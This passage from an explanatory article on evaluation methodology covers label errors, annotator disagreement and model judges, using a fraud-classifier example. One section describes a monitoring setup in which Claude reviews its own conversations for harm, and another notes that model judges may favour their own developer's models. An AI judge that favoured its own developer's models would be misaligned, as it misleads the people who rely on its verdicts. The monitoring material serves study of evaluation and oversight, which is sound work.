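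The correlation can be much higher. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied maths problems in which each template has many versions with different details. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. For coding tasks from the same software project, the typical correlation was only about 0.03, so grouping mattered much less.

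A developer can account for the groups after the test by using clustered standard errors, which Miller found to be up to three times as large as ordinary ones on real evaluations. But this needs a fair number of groups. When Qiu tried a similar correction, which resamples whole groups, the intervals were still too narrow with ten templates, and with a single software project they never contained the true score. It is better to avoid the problem when choosing the examples, by taking one conversation per user and adding more kinds of scam instead of more versions of each.

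## How far do wrong labels distort the score?

The intervals in the last section account only for random variation in which conversations were sampled. They are calculated as if every reference label were correct, and a bigger sample doesn't remove the error caused by wrong labels. With 40,000 conversations instead of 400, the developer would learn very precisely how often the classifier agrees with the labellers, including when the labellers are wrong.

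A label error is a label that is wrong by the task's definition. Unstated annotation conventions and items with no single right answer also cause problems, but rechecking labels against the definition doesn't fix them.

### Errors that fall at random

Suppose a task has two categories, the classifier's true accuracy is A, and a share e of the labels is wrong. Suppose also that the classifier is no more likely to be wrong on a mislabelled item than on any other. Its answer matches the label if both are right, which happens for a share A(1 − e) of items. It also matches if both are wrong, because with two categories there is only one wrong answer. That adds (1 − A)e:

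observed accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

A classifier that is right 95% of the time, tested on labels with 5% errors, gets 90.25% + 0.25% = 90.5%. Half of its apparent mistakes are really the labellers' mistakes. A perfect classifier would get 95%. Solving the formula for A gives:

A = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

The fraud classifier's measured accuracy of 92.5% would correspond to a true accuracy of 95.2% if 3% of the labels were wrong, and 97.2% if 5% were. If 7.5% were wrong, the classifier would be perfect and every apparent mistake would be a label error.

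To use the formula, the developer has to estimate e, for instance by carefully rechecking 100 labels chosen at random. If 5 are wrong, the 95% interval for e is 2.2% to 11.2%. The lower end gives a true accuracy of 94.5%, but the upper end gives 105%, which is impossible. If 11.2% of the labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would score only 88.8%, so a classifier could score 92.5% only by repeating some of the labellers' mistakes.

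Random errors also multiply the measured gap between two classifiers by 1 − 2e, as *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) notes for a related score. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a 2-point lead looks like 1.8 points. The paired comparison of prompts in the last section would then need about 1,440 items instead of 1,170.

### Errors that the classifier shares

Labellers and classifiers often find the same items difficult. If a fraudulent request comes at the end of a long conversation, a tired labeller and the classifier may both miss it. The test then counts the classifier's mistake as a correct answer.

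Let w be the share of the mislabelled items on which the classifier is wrong too. With two categories, those items raise the score by ew, and the other mislabelled items lower it by e(1 − w):

observed accuracy = A + e(2w − 1)

The score is too high if the classifier repeats more than half of the labellers' mistakes, and too low if it repeats fewer. Suppose 20 of the 400 fraud labels are wrong and the classifier makes the same mistake on 15 of them. If it matches 370 labels in total, its score is 92.5%. But 15 of those matches are errors, and 5 of the 30 mismatches are correct answers, so its true accuracy is 360 out of 400, or 90%.

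If nothing is known about w, the true accuracy can be anywhere within e of the observed accuracy, here between 87.5% and 97.5%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that a medical test's measured accuracy can also be too high or too low, depending on whether the test and the reference tend to err on the same patients.

### Rare categories suffer most

Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations involve fraud. The labellers miss 10 of these and wrongly mark 99 (1%) of the other 9,900 as fraud. Their overall error rate is only 1.1%, but 99 of the 189 conversations they label as fraud are harmless.

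A perfect classifier flags exactly the 100 real cases. Of these, 90 have a positive label, so its precision appears to be 90%. Its recall appears to be 90 out of 189, or 48%. This is the labellers' own precision, and it falls with prevalence just as a classifier's does:

| Prevalence | Apparent precision of a perfect classifier | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90% | 90.9% |
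| 1% | 90% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 8.3% |

At 1% prevalence, the developer could get most of the benefit of a full recheck by rereading only the 189 items labelled positive. Correcting the 99 false positives among them would raise the perfect classifier's apparent recall to 100%. Its apparent precision would stay at 90%, because ten true positives would still be labelled negative.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this problem for medical imaging models. Hospitals can test such models against labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' written reports. In one simulation, 1,000 of 10,000 patients had a disease, and the labeller found all of them but also gave a positive label to 10% of the healthy patients. A perfect imaging model then appeared to have a recall of 1,000 out of 1,900,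 or 53%. (The abstract gives this figure for a labeller with 95% specificity, but the results section gives 90%, and the arithmetic agrees. At 95% it would be 69%.)

For common diseases the problem is reversed. At 90% prevalence, a labeller that missed 10% of the positives lowered a perfect model's measured specificity to 53%.

Chavoshi and colleagues also calculated the best and worst cases for an imaging model with 95% recall and 95% specificity. At 10% prevalence, with a labeller that had 90% recall and 95% specificity, the model's apparent recall could vary by 37 percentage points depending on how much the model's errors overlapped with the labeller's. The scores were consistently too low in their random trials, which assumed that the errors were independent. If the model and the labeller both miss faint signs of disease, the score could be too high.

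### An audit of 400,000 labels

In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that popular test sets had an average label error rate of 3.3% (cited in Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*). A recent audit found a much higher rate in RVL-CDIP, the most popular benchmark for sorting scanned documents into types such as letters, invoices and CVs.

For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years checking all 400,000 labels. They worked in single-category batches of 1,000 documents and recorded whether each document met that category's written criteria. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" answer and a sample of the "yes" answers. On a sample of 1,500 documents, the chance-corrected agreement between annotators was 0.74.

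In the full audit, 10.5% of the documents had wrong labels. About half of these (5.2% of the total) fitted none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate was 1.5% for CVs but 31.3% for letters, and 84% of the letters that received a new label were really memos. An earlier check of 16,000 documents gave a similar error rate of 8.1%, not counting documents that fitted several categories, compared with 9.0% for the same part of the data in the full audit.

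The 10.5% figure is partly a matter of convention, because the benchmark's makers never defined the categories and Larson and Leach had to write the criteria themselves. For example, scanned cheques appear under both "budget" and "invoice". The new criteria assign them to "budget", where they are more common, so a cheque labelled "invoice" now counts as an error.

The best reported accuracy on the benchmark is 98.8%. If about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score only about 89.5%, so a model that scores 98.8% must have reproduced nearly nine-tenths of the wrong labels. Models can learn these errors because they follow patterns that also appear in the training data. Many pages also carry identification codes from the original archive, which help a trained model guess the official label even when the page's content doesn't support it.

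Zero-shot models, which choose from the category names without training on the benchmark, can't have learned its mistakes in this way. Larson and Leach scored ten such runs and 15 trained models on the 40,000 test pages. They then dropped the 4,719 pages with wrong or doubtful labels. In a third version, they gave 1,166 of those pages a corrected label and left out the rest. These are some of the results:

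| Model | Original labels | Suspect pages dropped | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (trained) | 94.8% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| SVM on text and image features (trained) | 93.1% | 96.8% | 94.8% |
| Jev, given the page image | 72.1% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, given the text | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.8% |
| Jev, given the text | 67.0% | 72.9% | 72.3% |
| CLIP, given the page image | 43.7% | 46.8% | 46.6% |

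Dropping the suspect pages raised the zero-shot scores by 3.1 to 6.8 points and the trained models' scores by 2.3 to 4.1. These figures imply that Jev, reading the text, matched the original label on only about 23% of the dropped pages, while LayoutLMv3 matched it on about 77%. On the pages with a corrected label, LayoutLMv3 gave the original, wrong label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7% of the time.

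The original test therefore understated the zero-shot models' accuracy more than the trained models', but label errors explain only a small part of the gap between them. With the corrected labels, Jev is still 16 points behind LayoutLMv3 when it reads the page image.

### Whether the ranking survives

Random label errors shrink every gap between classifiers' scores by the same factor, so on average they don't change which classifier scores highest. Errors that a classifier shares with the labels can change it. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference strongly biased the measured difference between two medical tests only if one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not.

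Similarly, on RVL-CDIP's original labels, LayoutLMv3 beat the SVM (support vector machine), a much simpler statistical classifier, by 1.7 points, but on the corrected labels the SVM led by 0.2. That lead is tiny, but the SVM also did better on 1,002 pages from other sources, with 89.8% accuracy against LayoutLMv3's 83.7%. Both models had trained on the original labels. The new pages also look different from the old ones, so label errors may not explain the whole gap.

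The ten zero-shot runs, by contrast, stayed in almost the same order when Larson and Leach corrected the labels. Only two models changed places, and they were less than a point apart both before and after the correction.

Even very high rates of wrong labels don't always change a ranking much. In ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers (Guo, 2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?*). When Guo scored models against labels from a human recheck, the best model's accuracy changed by 1.0 point and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

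Wrong labels are more likely to change a ranking when the systems' scores are close. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the items in one part of BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, contain errors. At that rate, the scores on this part can't reliably separate the top system from the next 20.

Two prompts for the same model probably share most of their mistakes, so wrong labels are less likely to reverse their ranking. A reversal is more likely if a developer has revised one prompt to fit the labels, because the revisions may lead the classifier to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

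### Finding suspect labels

A developer who can't recheck everything can look first at items whose labels a good model considers very unlikely. One well-known method, confident learning, trains a model on the labelled data and compares its predicted probabilities with the labels. It works if errors are rare and scattered. Larson and Leach found that it failed on RVL-CDIP because the model had learned the systematic errors and gave the wrong labels high probabilities.

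Models that have never seen the labels avoid this problem. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 multiple-choice and preference questions. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it describes how the chance of a correct answer rises with a student's ability. Here, it describes the chance that a model agrees with the reference label:

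P(agree) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

The model's ability is θ, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each question has a difficulty b and a steepness a. The floor c is how often very weak models agree with the label, and the ceiling d is how often extremely strong ones do.

On a hard question, stronger models agree with a correct label more often than weaker models do, so if they agree less often, the label is probably wrong. To find such labels, Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once at 0, and ranked the questions by how much better the second version fitted.

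Of the top 200 questions, 95% had wrong labels. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the label, reached 91.5%. Counting disagreement among all the models reached only 73.5%. A developer without 114 models can therefore probably do well by using only a few strong ones.

The "truth" in this comparison came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models, so the 95% partly measures how well models agree with one another. The method also misses many faulty questions. Land and Bikel report that 81% of the 874 flagged questions, and 3% of the others, had a wrong label or no clear answer. That is about 710 faulty questions among those flagged and 550 among the rest.

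Agreement between models is weaker evidence that their answer is correct than it may seem, because models can make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two of its three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have done so in 26% to 27% of cases. In a yes/no task, two models that are both wrong always agree because there is only one wrong answer.

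Using a model to decide which labels are wrong has limits too. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 label errors in a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. When two other companies' models reviewed the same pairs, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. It is safer to have a person review each example a model flags, without seeing the old label, than to accept the model's verdict.

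In Guo's results, 61% of the ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% of all the photographs. If the fraud developer keeps a file of conversations that every prompt so far has failed on, many of them may be mislabeled rather than hard.

### The trap of checking only the failures

Rechecking only the labels that the classifier disagrees with saves time but biases the result. The corrections can raise the score but never lower it, because this method misses items where the classifier and the label agree and are both wrong.

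Suppose 16 of the 400 fraud labels are wrong. The classifier was right in eight of those cases, which are among the 30 mismatches. In the other eight, which are among the 370 matches, it made the same mistake as the labeller. The two groups cancel out, so the true accuracy is the same as the observed 92.5%. A developer who rechecks only the mismatches will find the first eight and report 378 out of 400, or 94.5%.

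The remedy is to recheck a random share of the matches as well. If the developer rereads 100 of the 370 and finds 2 wrong labels, the whole group probably contains about 7.4:

corrected accuracy = (370 + 8 − 7.4) / 400 = 92.7%

The interval is wide, roughly 88% to 94%, because it depends on only two discoveries. Rechecking all 370 items would remove this uncertainty and take about three hours at 30 seconds each. Either way, the developer should mix the matches and mismatches and hide the old labels and the classifier's answers, because a reviewer who knows that an item counts as a failure may look harder for a reason to excuse it.

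*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its own safety classifier, shows how much one-sided rechecking can change a score. The company reviewed 1,420 of its classifiers' apparent failures against its own policy and decided that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of them. For the smaller classifier, these corrections cut the measured share of missed harmful prompts from 9.5% to 3.1% and raised F1 from 0.909 to 0.953.

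The corrected scores may be too high, because nobody reviewed the classifier's apparent successes. The report calls the scores "a conservative lower bound" because failures that nobody reviewed still count against the classifier. But the reviewers judged 77% of the prompts it had supposedly missed to be harmless, such as a request for a joke about men. If annotators often labelled harmless prompts as harmful, some of the prompts that the classifier "correctly" flagged were probably harmless too, and should count as false alarms. The classifier had also trained on the policy that served as the standard, so some of the "mislabels" may just be differences between two policies.

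Medical researchers call one-sided rechecking "discrepancy analysis" or "discrepant testing." *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates. Evaluators can still learn from the failures without changing the score. In *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, researchers retested samples on which a new test and the reference disagreed and published the results, but kept the original accuracy figures.

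Even a fair recheck of a large dataset can take thousands of expert reviews. In a study of 33,403 species labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya, Lin and colleagues found that estimating the error rate to within 2 percentage points took 4,154 reviews with simple random sampling and a standard statistical guarantee. Their own method typically needed 603. It directs more reviews to groups of records whose labels look uncertain, then weights the results to correct for this. Its guarantee holds no matter when the auditor stops, even if they stop as soon as the result looks good.

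The same study also found that a few kinds of error can matter far more than the overall error rate. A cow mislabelled as a lion adds a rare species to the records, while confusing two common antelopes changes little. The biodiversity score was 8.16 with the original labels but only 4.94 after experts checked them.

A developer who only wants to know which of two yes/no prompts is more accurate can recheck just the items on which the prompts disagree, as in the last section. This doesn't bias the comparison as long as the developer rechecks all of those items, not only the ones the preferred prompt got wrong.

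## What does accuracy mean when competent annotators disagree?

A recheck can correct a label only if the reviewer can tell which label is right. Careful people who have read the same definition still disagree on some items, so a classifier's score depends partly on whose judgments were used to label the test set.

### Why annotators disagree

Suppose two people label the 400 fraud conversations separately and differ on 40 of them. Sometimes the disagreement is a label error because one of them missed a message. Sometimes the definition doesn't cover the case. For example, if fraud means "obtaining money by deception", it's unclear whether a job applicant who invents a qualification counts, but one more sentence in the guidelines would settle that. Guidelines can't settle every case in which a user wants a realistic letter from a bank "for a short story", because the annotators have to guess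 what the user intends, and one may be more suspicious than the other.

Rereading helps only with the missed messages, and a better rule only with the gaps in the definition, so it is worth finding out how common each cause is. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, did this while building a test of whether AI models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. They recorded researchers discussing their disagreements and had a language model sort 129 of these by main cause:

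| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how well the proposal answered the question it was written for | 5% |
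| Other | 19% |

More care, clearer text or better instructions might have prevented about 28% of these disagreements, and better knowledge of earlier work another 9%. But 44% came from different expectations or priorities, which rereading probably would not have resolved.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who rarely find fraud will agree on most conversations even if they never agree on a case of fraud. Suppose they label 1,000 live conversations like this:

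| | Second annotator: fraud | Second annotator: not fraud |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: fraud | 8 | 12 |
| First annotator: not fraud | 12 | 968 |

Two annotators agreed on 976 of 1,000 conversations, or 97.6%. But of the 32 conversations in which at least one of them saw fraud, they agreed on only 8.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of positive labels:

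kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each annotator labels 2% of conversations as fraud, so chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.08%. Observed agreement is 97.6%, so kappa is (0.976 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.39, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled among the items. On a numerical scale, it can also weight large differences more heavily than small ones. In this example, alpha is also 0.39.

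Raw agreement and kappa both depend on prevalence as well as on the annotators. Suppose two annotators each have a recall of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and make their mistakes independently. At 50% prevalence they agree on 89% of items and kappa is 0.78. At 1% they agree on 96%, but kappa is 0.27. A developer who moves from a balanced test set to live traffic, where positives are rare, should expect kappa to fall even if the annotators are as careful as before. It helps to publish the full two-by-two table of the annotators' labels, so that readers can see how often they agree on positives.

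High agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, because both annotators may misread victims' questions in the same way. Annotators who discuss an item before labelling it may also agree only because one of them gave way. Agreement between annotators who worked separately is better evidence, though they may still have learned the same mistake from the same guidelines.

### What a majority vote hides

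Many projects collect three labels per item and keep the most common one. A vote of two to one then looks the same in the test set as a unanimous vote.

Suppose three competent annotators label the 400 fraud conversations and split on 60 of them. The classifier's answer differs from the majority label on 20 of those 60, and from the unanimous label on 10 of the other 340. Its overall accuracy is 92.5%, which combines 97.1% on the unanimous items with 66.7% on the split ones. Two-thirds of the answers counted as errors are ones that one of the three annotators also gave.

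A majority vote can also override expert judgement. If one annotator in five has worked in insurance and can recognise an inflated claim, such annotators will form a majority on only about 10% of randomly chosen panels of three. On the other 90%, the rest of the panel can outvote anyone who recognises the claim as inflated.

### When more than one answer is defensible

Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that forcing annotators to choose one rating can lead a developer to pick the wrong model judge. "Rating indeterminacy" is their term for when an item has several ratings that could reasonably be called correct. Annotators who have to choose one will follow some habit, such as giving users the benefit of the doubt. A model may choose differently even if it would accept the same set of ratings as reasonable.

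Here is how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose 70 of 100 conversations are clear and 30 could reasonably go either way:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 70 clear items | 68 | 60 |
| Matches the annotators' habit on the other 30 | 12 | 27 |
| Score with one forced answer per item | 80% | 87% |
| Score if every defensible answer counts | 98% | 90% |

The forced-choice test favours B, which makes five times as many real mistakes.

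Guerdan and colleagues instead ask annotators to mark every answer they consider reasonable. For each item, they calculate the share of annotators who accept each answer. They compare these shares with each judge's ratings and choose the judge that comes closest. In experiments with nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, judges chosen with the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen this way. A developer whose items are mostly clear should expect a smaller gap.

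This method requires some discipline from annotators. If an annotator marks both answers as acceptable whenever a conversation is tiring to read, the test becomes too lenient because almost any output will pass.

### Whether a model can replace an annotator

If people disagree with one another, a model doesn't have to match any one of them perfectly to be as useful as a person. Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test. It requires at least three annotators who have labelled the same modest set of items:

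1. Set one annotator aside.
2. On each item, see whether the model's label or that annotator's label matches more of the remaining annotators. The better match gets a point, and both get one if they tie.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model earned a point, and the same share for the annotator.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the fact that the model is cheaper, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the annotators are experts and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers.
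5. Repeat this for each annotator, with a correction for the number of tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the model and one annotator tie on 80 of 100 items, the model does better on 8, and the annotator does better on 12. The model then does at least as well as the annotator on a share of 0.88 of the items, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 0.92. With a margin of 0.2 the model passes easily, but with a margin of 0.1 the evidence is too weak for it to pass (p is about 0.09). The tester should therefore choose the margin before seeing the results.

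The test can also be far too easy to pass when the category is rare. Suppose a random sample of 100 live conversations contains one case of fraud. A program that never flags anything would tie with a good annotator on 99 conversations and lose on one, so it would pass. A sample with plenty of positives prevents this.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets and found that models could sometimes replace human annotators. Those models are now old, but *AltRA-Test* (2026) reports similar results with a newer version of the test, which works even when different people label different items. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label, and checks that agreement within the panel doesn't fall by more than a set amount. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the cases, depending mainly on the task, so passing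 on one task doesn't reliably predict passing on another.

In both versions, a pass means only that the model fits in with the group, including any mistakes that the group shares.

### Definitions that change during labelling

People often don't know exactly what they mean by a category until they have seen some examples. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, noticed this while studying a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but their criteria changed as they graded. The researchers call this criteria drift. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them all down in advance.

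In a test set, labels from the first morning may therefore follow a different rule from those of the last afternoon. Labeling in rounds helps prevent this. The annotators of the fraud conversations could label 50 separately, discuss their disagreements, revise the guidelines, and repeat with 50 new ones until the guidelines stop changing. They should then relabel any conversations from earlier rounds that will go into the test set. They should measure kappa on a fresh batch, labeled separately under the final guidelines, because agreement on conversations they have already discussed will be too high.

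The annotators also shouldn't see the classifier's answers during these rounds. If they do, they may adjust the definition to suit those answers, which would raise the score without improving the classifier. The definition may change again when new kinds of input appear, so each label should include the version of the guidelines it follows.

### How TASTE measures human performance

TASTE's only standard is human opinion. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

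Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other discussion pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. After the discussions, they shared it 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences held with strong confidence after discussion, at 68%. Agreement on strongly held preferences was 59% before discussion, but the increase could be luck because there were only 70 comparisons before and 58 after.

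Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, had scored them at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. The reference label for each pair is that researcher's preference, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. So to estimate how well another person would do, they drew a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers who had judged it but hadn't discussed it with the person who supplied the label. The proposal with the higher score counted as the human choice. This choice matched the label 77.4% of the time on 85 pairs, and the other seven pairs were ties. Counting the ties as half right would give about 75%.

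The figure also depends on which pairs stayed in the benchmark. When Baig and colleagues randomly chose which pairs to keep, it ranged from 70% to 82%. A more typical measure uses only pairs that another researcher had scored in full. It gives 83%, but Baig and colleagues point out that it covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, or about 55 of the 92 (95% Wilson interval 50% to 69%). Someone guessing at random would match 55 or more about 4% of the time, but the best of 19 independent guessers would do so about half the time. Fable 5's score is therefore weak evidence that it can predict these preferences better than chance.

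The 92 pairs aren't independent, because four proposals appear in 40 of them. If they were independent, the gap between people and Fable 5 would probably be real, since the interval for the human figure is about 67% to 85%. On the other 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and people about 70%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few pairs.

The comparison also gave people an advantage, since they had discussed the proposals and the models had not. When a reader raised this on LessWrong, a co-author agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

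Seven of the 19 models matched fewer than half of the labels, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest score, 41%. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in most tests of this size, so even 41% could be due to chance. A score clearly below that range would mean that a model can tell the proposals apart but tends to prefer the ones the researchers liked less.

Results on 18 of the pairs suggest how this could happen. Both proposals in each of these pairs answered the same research question, and Fable 5 matched only 31% of the labels when it could see the question. The instructions told researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models' explanations often relied on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models did 17 points better on these pairs. So part of the gap comes from models failing to follow a labelling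 rule, which is weak evidence of how well they judge research.

### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

It is tempting to treat 77% as the highest score a model could get on TASTE. But if each pair has a right answer, a model that always finds it should score higher than that. Suppose each researcher finds the right answer with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

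agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If annotators agree on 77.4% of items, a is 0.87. A perfect model would then match 87% of the labels, because the other 13% are wrong.

A model could even exceed 87% by learning the habits of the researcher who supplied the labels, such as a dislike of projects based on synthetic data. It would then predict that researcher better, but might be no better at judging research. If some of the pairs have no right answer, the calculation doesn't apply to them, and 77% only measures how well others' scores predict one researcher's labels.

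### One rule or a range of answers

Some developers settle disagreements by writing a more detailed rule and having an adjudicator make the final decision on disputed items. Others keep all the annotators' labels and score the classifier against their full distribution.

The first approach suits decisions that must be consistent and that someone is responsible for. If a company closes accounts for fraud, two customers who did the same thing should get the same treatment, and the company has the authority to decide where the line is. The developer can also put a rule into the prompt. But an adjudicator can make labels consistent without making them true. If one person decides the 60 split conversations, 15% of the test measures agreement with that person.

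The second approach suits categories that consist of people's reactions, such as whether a joke is offensive, and judgements on which experts have good reasons to differ. Anglin and colleagues mention psychological concepts whose definitions are themselves contested. Here an adjudicator would replace real information with one opinion. A developer can instead compare the classifier's probability with the share of annotators who chose the label, for example by averaging this over all items:

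error = (classifier's probability − share of annotators)²

If seven out of ten annotators call a joke offensive, a classifier that gives a probability of 0.70 has a squared error of 0 against that share, and one that gives 0.95 has an error of 0.0625. If the classifiers were scored against the majority label instead, the one that gave 0.95 would look better.

Measuring how people split on an item takes many more labels. If people in general split 70 to 30, a panel of three will be unanimous 37% of the time, so three labels can't show the split. At 30 seconds per label and $20 an hour, ten labels for each of 400 conversations would cost about $670, compared with $67 for one label each.

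A compromise that takes less work is to write the best rule possible, have an adjudicator apply it, and report accuracy separately for the items on which the annotators had agreed and those on which they had split. Baig and colleagues did something similar when they divided their pairs by whether most of the other researchers' scores supported the label. Fable 5 matched 64% of the 63 labels with that support and 56% of the 16 without it.

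Later outcomes can sometimes settle disagreements between annotators. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) also measures research judgement, but scores models by the results of the experiments they design, so its findings don't depend on which researchers supplied the labels. On its eight tasks, Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts by a margin equivalent to having 2.3 times as much computing power for experiments (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict TASTE, because *TasteVal* tests a newer model on a different part of research. The fraud developer could likewise check some disputed conversations against later complaints from victims, but only where someone attempted the fraud and a victim noticed it.

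## Can another language model supply the missing labels?

One person would need about 83 hours to label 10,000 conversations at 30 seconds each. Jev judged a similar number of paddo's product pairs in 13 minutes for $0.32. A developer who can't afford human labels may use a model judge for the reference labels instead. The classifier's score is then the share of its answers that match the judge's.

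### What agreement with a judge measures

The 78% mentioned earlier for Anthropic's self-assessment, in which Claude reviews its own conversations, is a score of this kind. It is the share of a stronger prompted classifier's flags that the self-assessment also raises. Zhang and colleagues report that the share is 94% for high-priority conversations.

True recall could be higher or lower than the measured 78%. Suppose 1,000 conversations are truly harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment catches 624 of those 800. If it also misses the 200 that the stronger classifier missed, its recall is 62.4%. If it catches all 200, its recall is 82.4%, but the test counts those 200 as false positives.

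According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), Anthropic taught Claude self-assessment using examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then rewarded it for, among other things, giving priority scores close to that model's. If the stronger model doesn't recognise some kind of harm, Claude probably won't either, and testing Claude against labels from that model or a closely related one couldn't reveal the gap.

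In the same report, the share caught rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. Larger models may be better at recognising harm, or their judgements, including the mistaken ones, may be closer to those of the reference. Agreement alone can't show which explanation is right. The results of using self-assessment in practice are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues say that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which no agreement score could have shown.

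Some tests mix human labels with labels from a model judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories in a test suite, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model. Readers could easily miss this if they saw only that the labels were "calibrated against experts".

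### Keeping only the items on which models agree

A developer might trust a label more if several judges agree on it. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) used this idea to build ContentBench, a benchmark for sorting short posts about academic research into five categories: sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, neutral questions, and statements about procedure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. Those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled each post separately, and a post entered the benchmark only if all three gave it the same label. Haman also read all 1,000 posts with their labels. The best low-cost models matched 97% to 99% of the labels.

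Keeping only the items on which all judges agree removes many of the hard ones, because judges tend to disagree on them. Suppose a yes/no task has 800 easy items, on which each of three judges is right 99% of the time, and 200 hard ones, on which each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three agree on 97% of the easy items but only 37% of the hard ones, so the hard items' share of the test falls from 20% to about 9%. A classifier that is right on 98% of the easy items and 70% of the hard ones has a true accuracy of 92.4%, but it would score about 95% against the judges' labels on the remaining items.

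In ContentBench itself, the rule can't have removed many posts, since the jury agreed on 500 of the 518 candidates for the main half of the benchmark. Most of the selection happened earlier, when the prompt specified posts that make a single point and are easy for a human reader to interpret. Real posts often mix praise with criticism, but the prompt made such posts unlikely.

The other half of the benchmark is 500 sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, misclassified. These are difficult for weak models, and one small open model recognised only 4% of them as sarcastic. But several current low-cost models recognise all 500. The set can't include posts that are hard for frontier models, because those models would have disagreed about them.

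If all three judges make the same mistake, the wrong label enters the test unless Haman noticed it while reading the post next to its label. Judges may also favour models from their own developer. The four highest-scoring low-cost models are all Google's, and a Google model wrote half the posts and was one of the judges. Google's models may simply be the best for the task, and the other two judges limit any favouritism, but we can't tell from the data whether it affected the scores. Haman fairly describes the scores as agreement with a documented procedure on clear cases.

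### How often models make the same mistake

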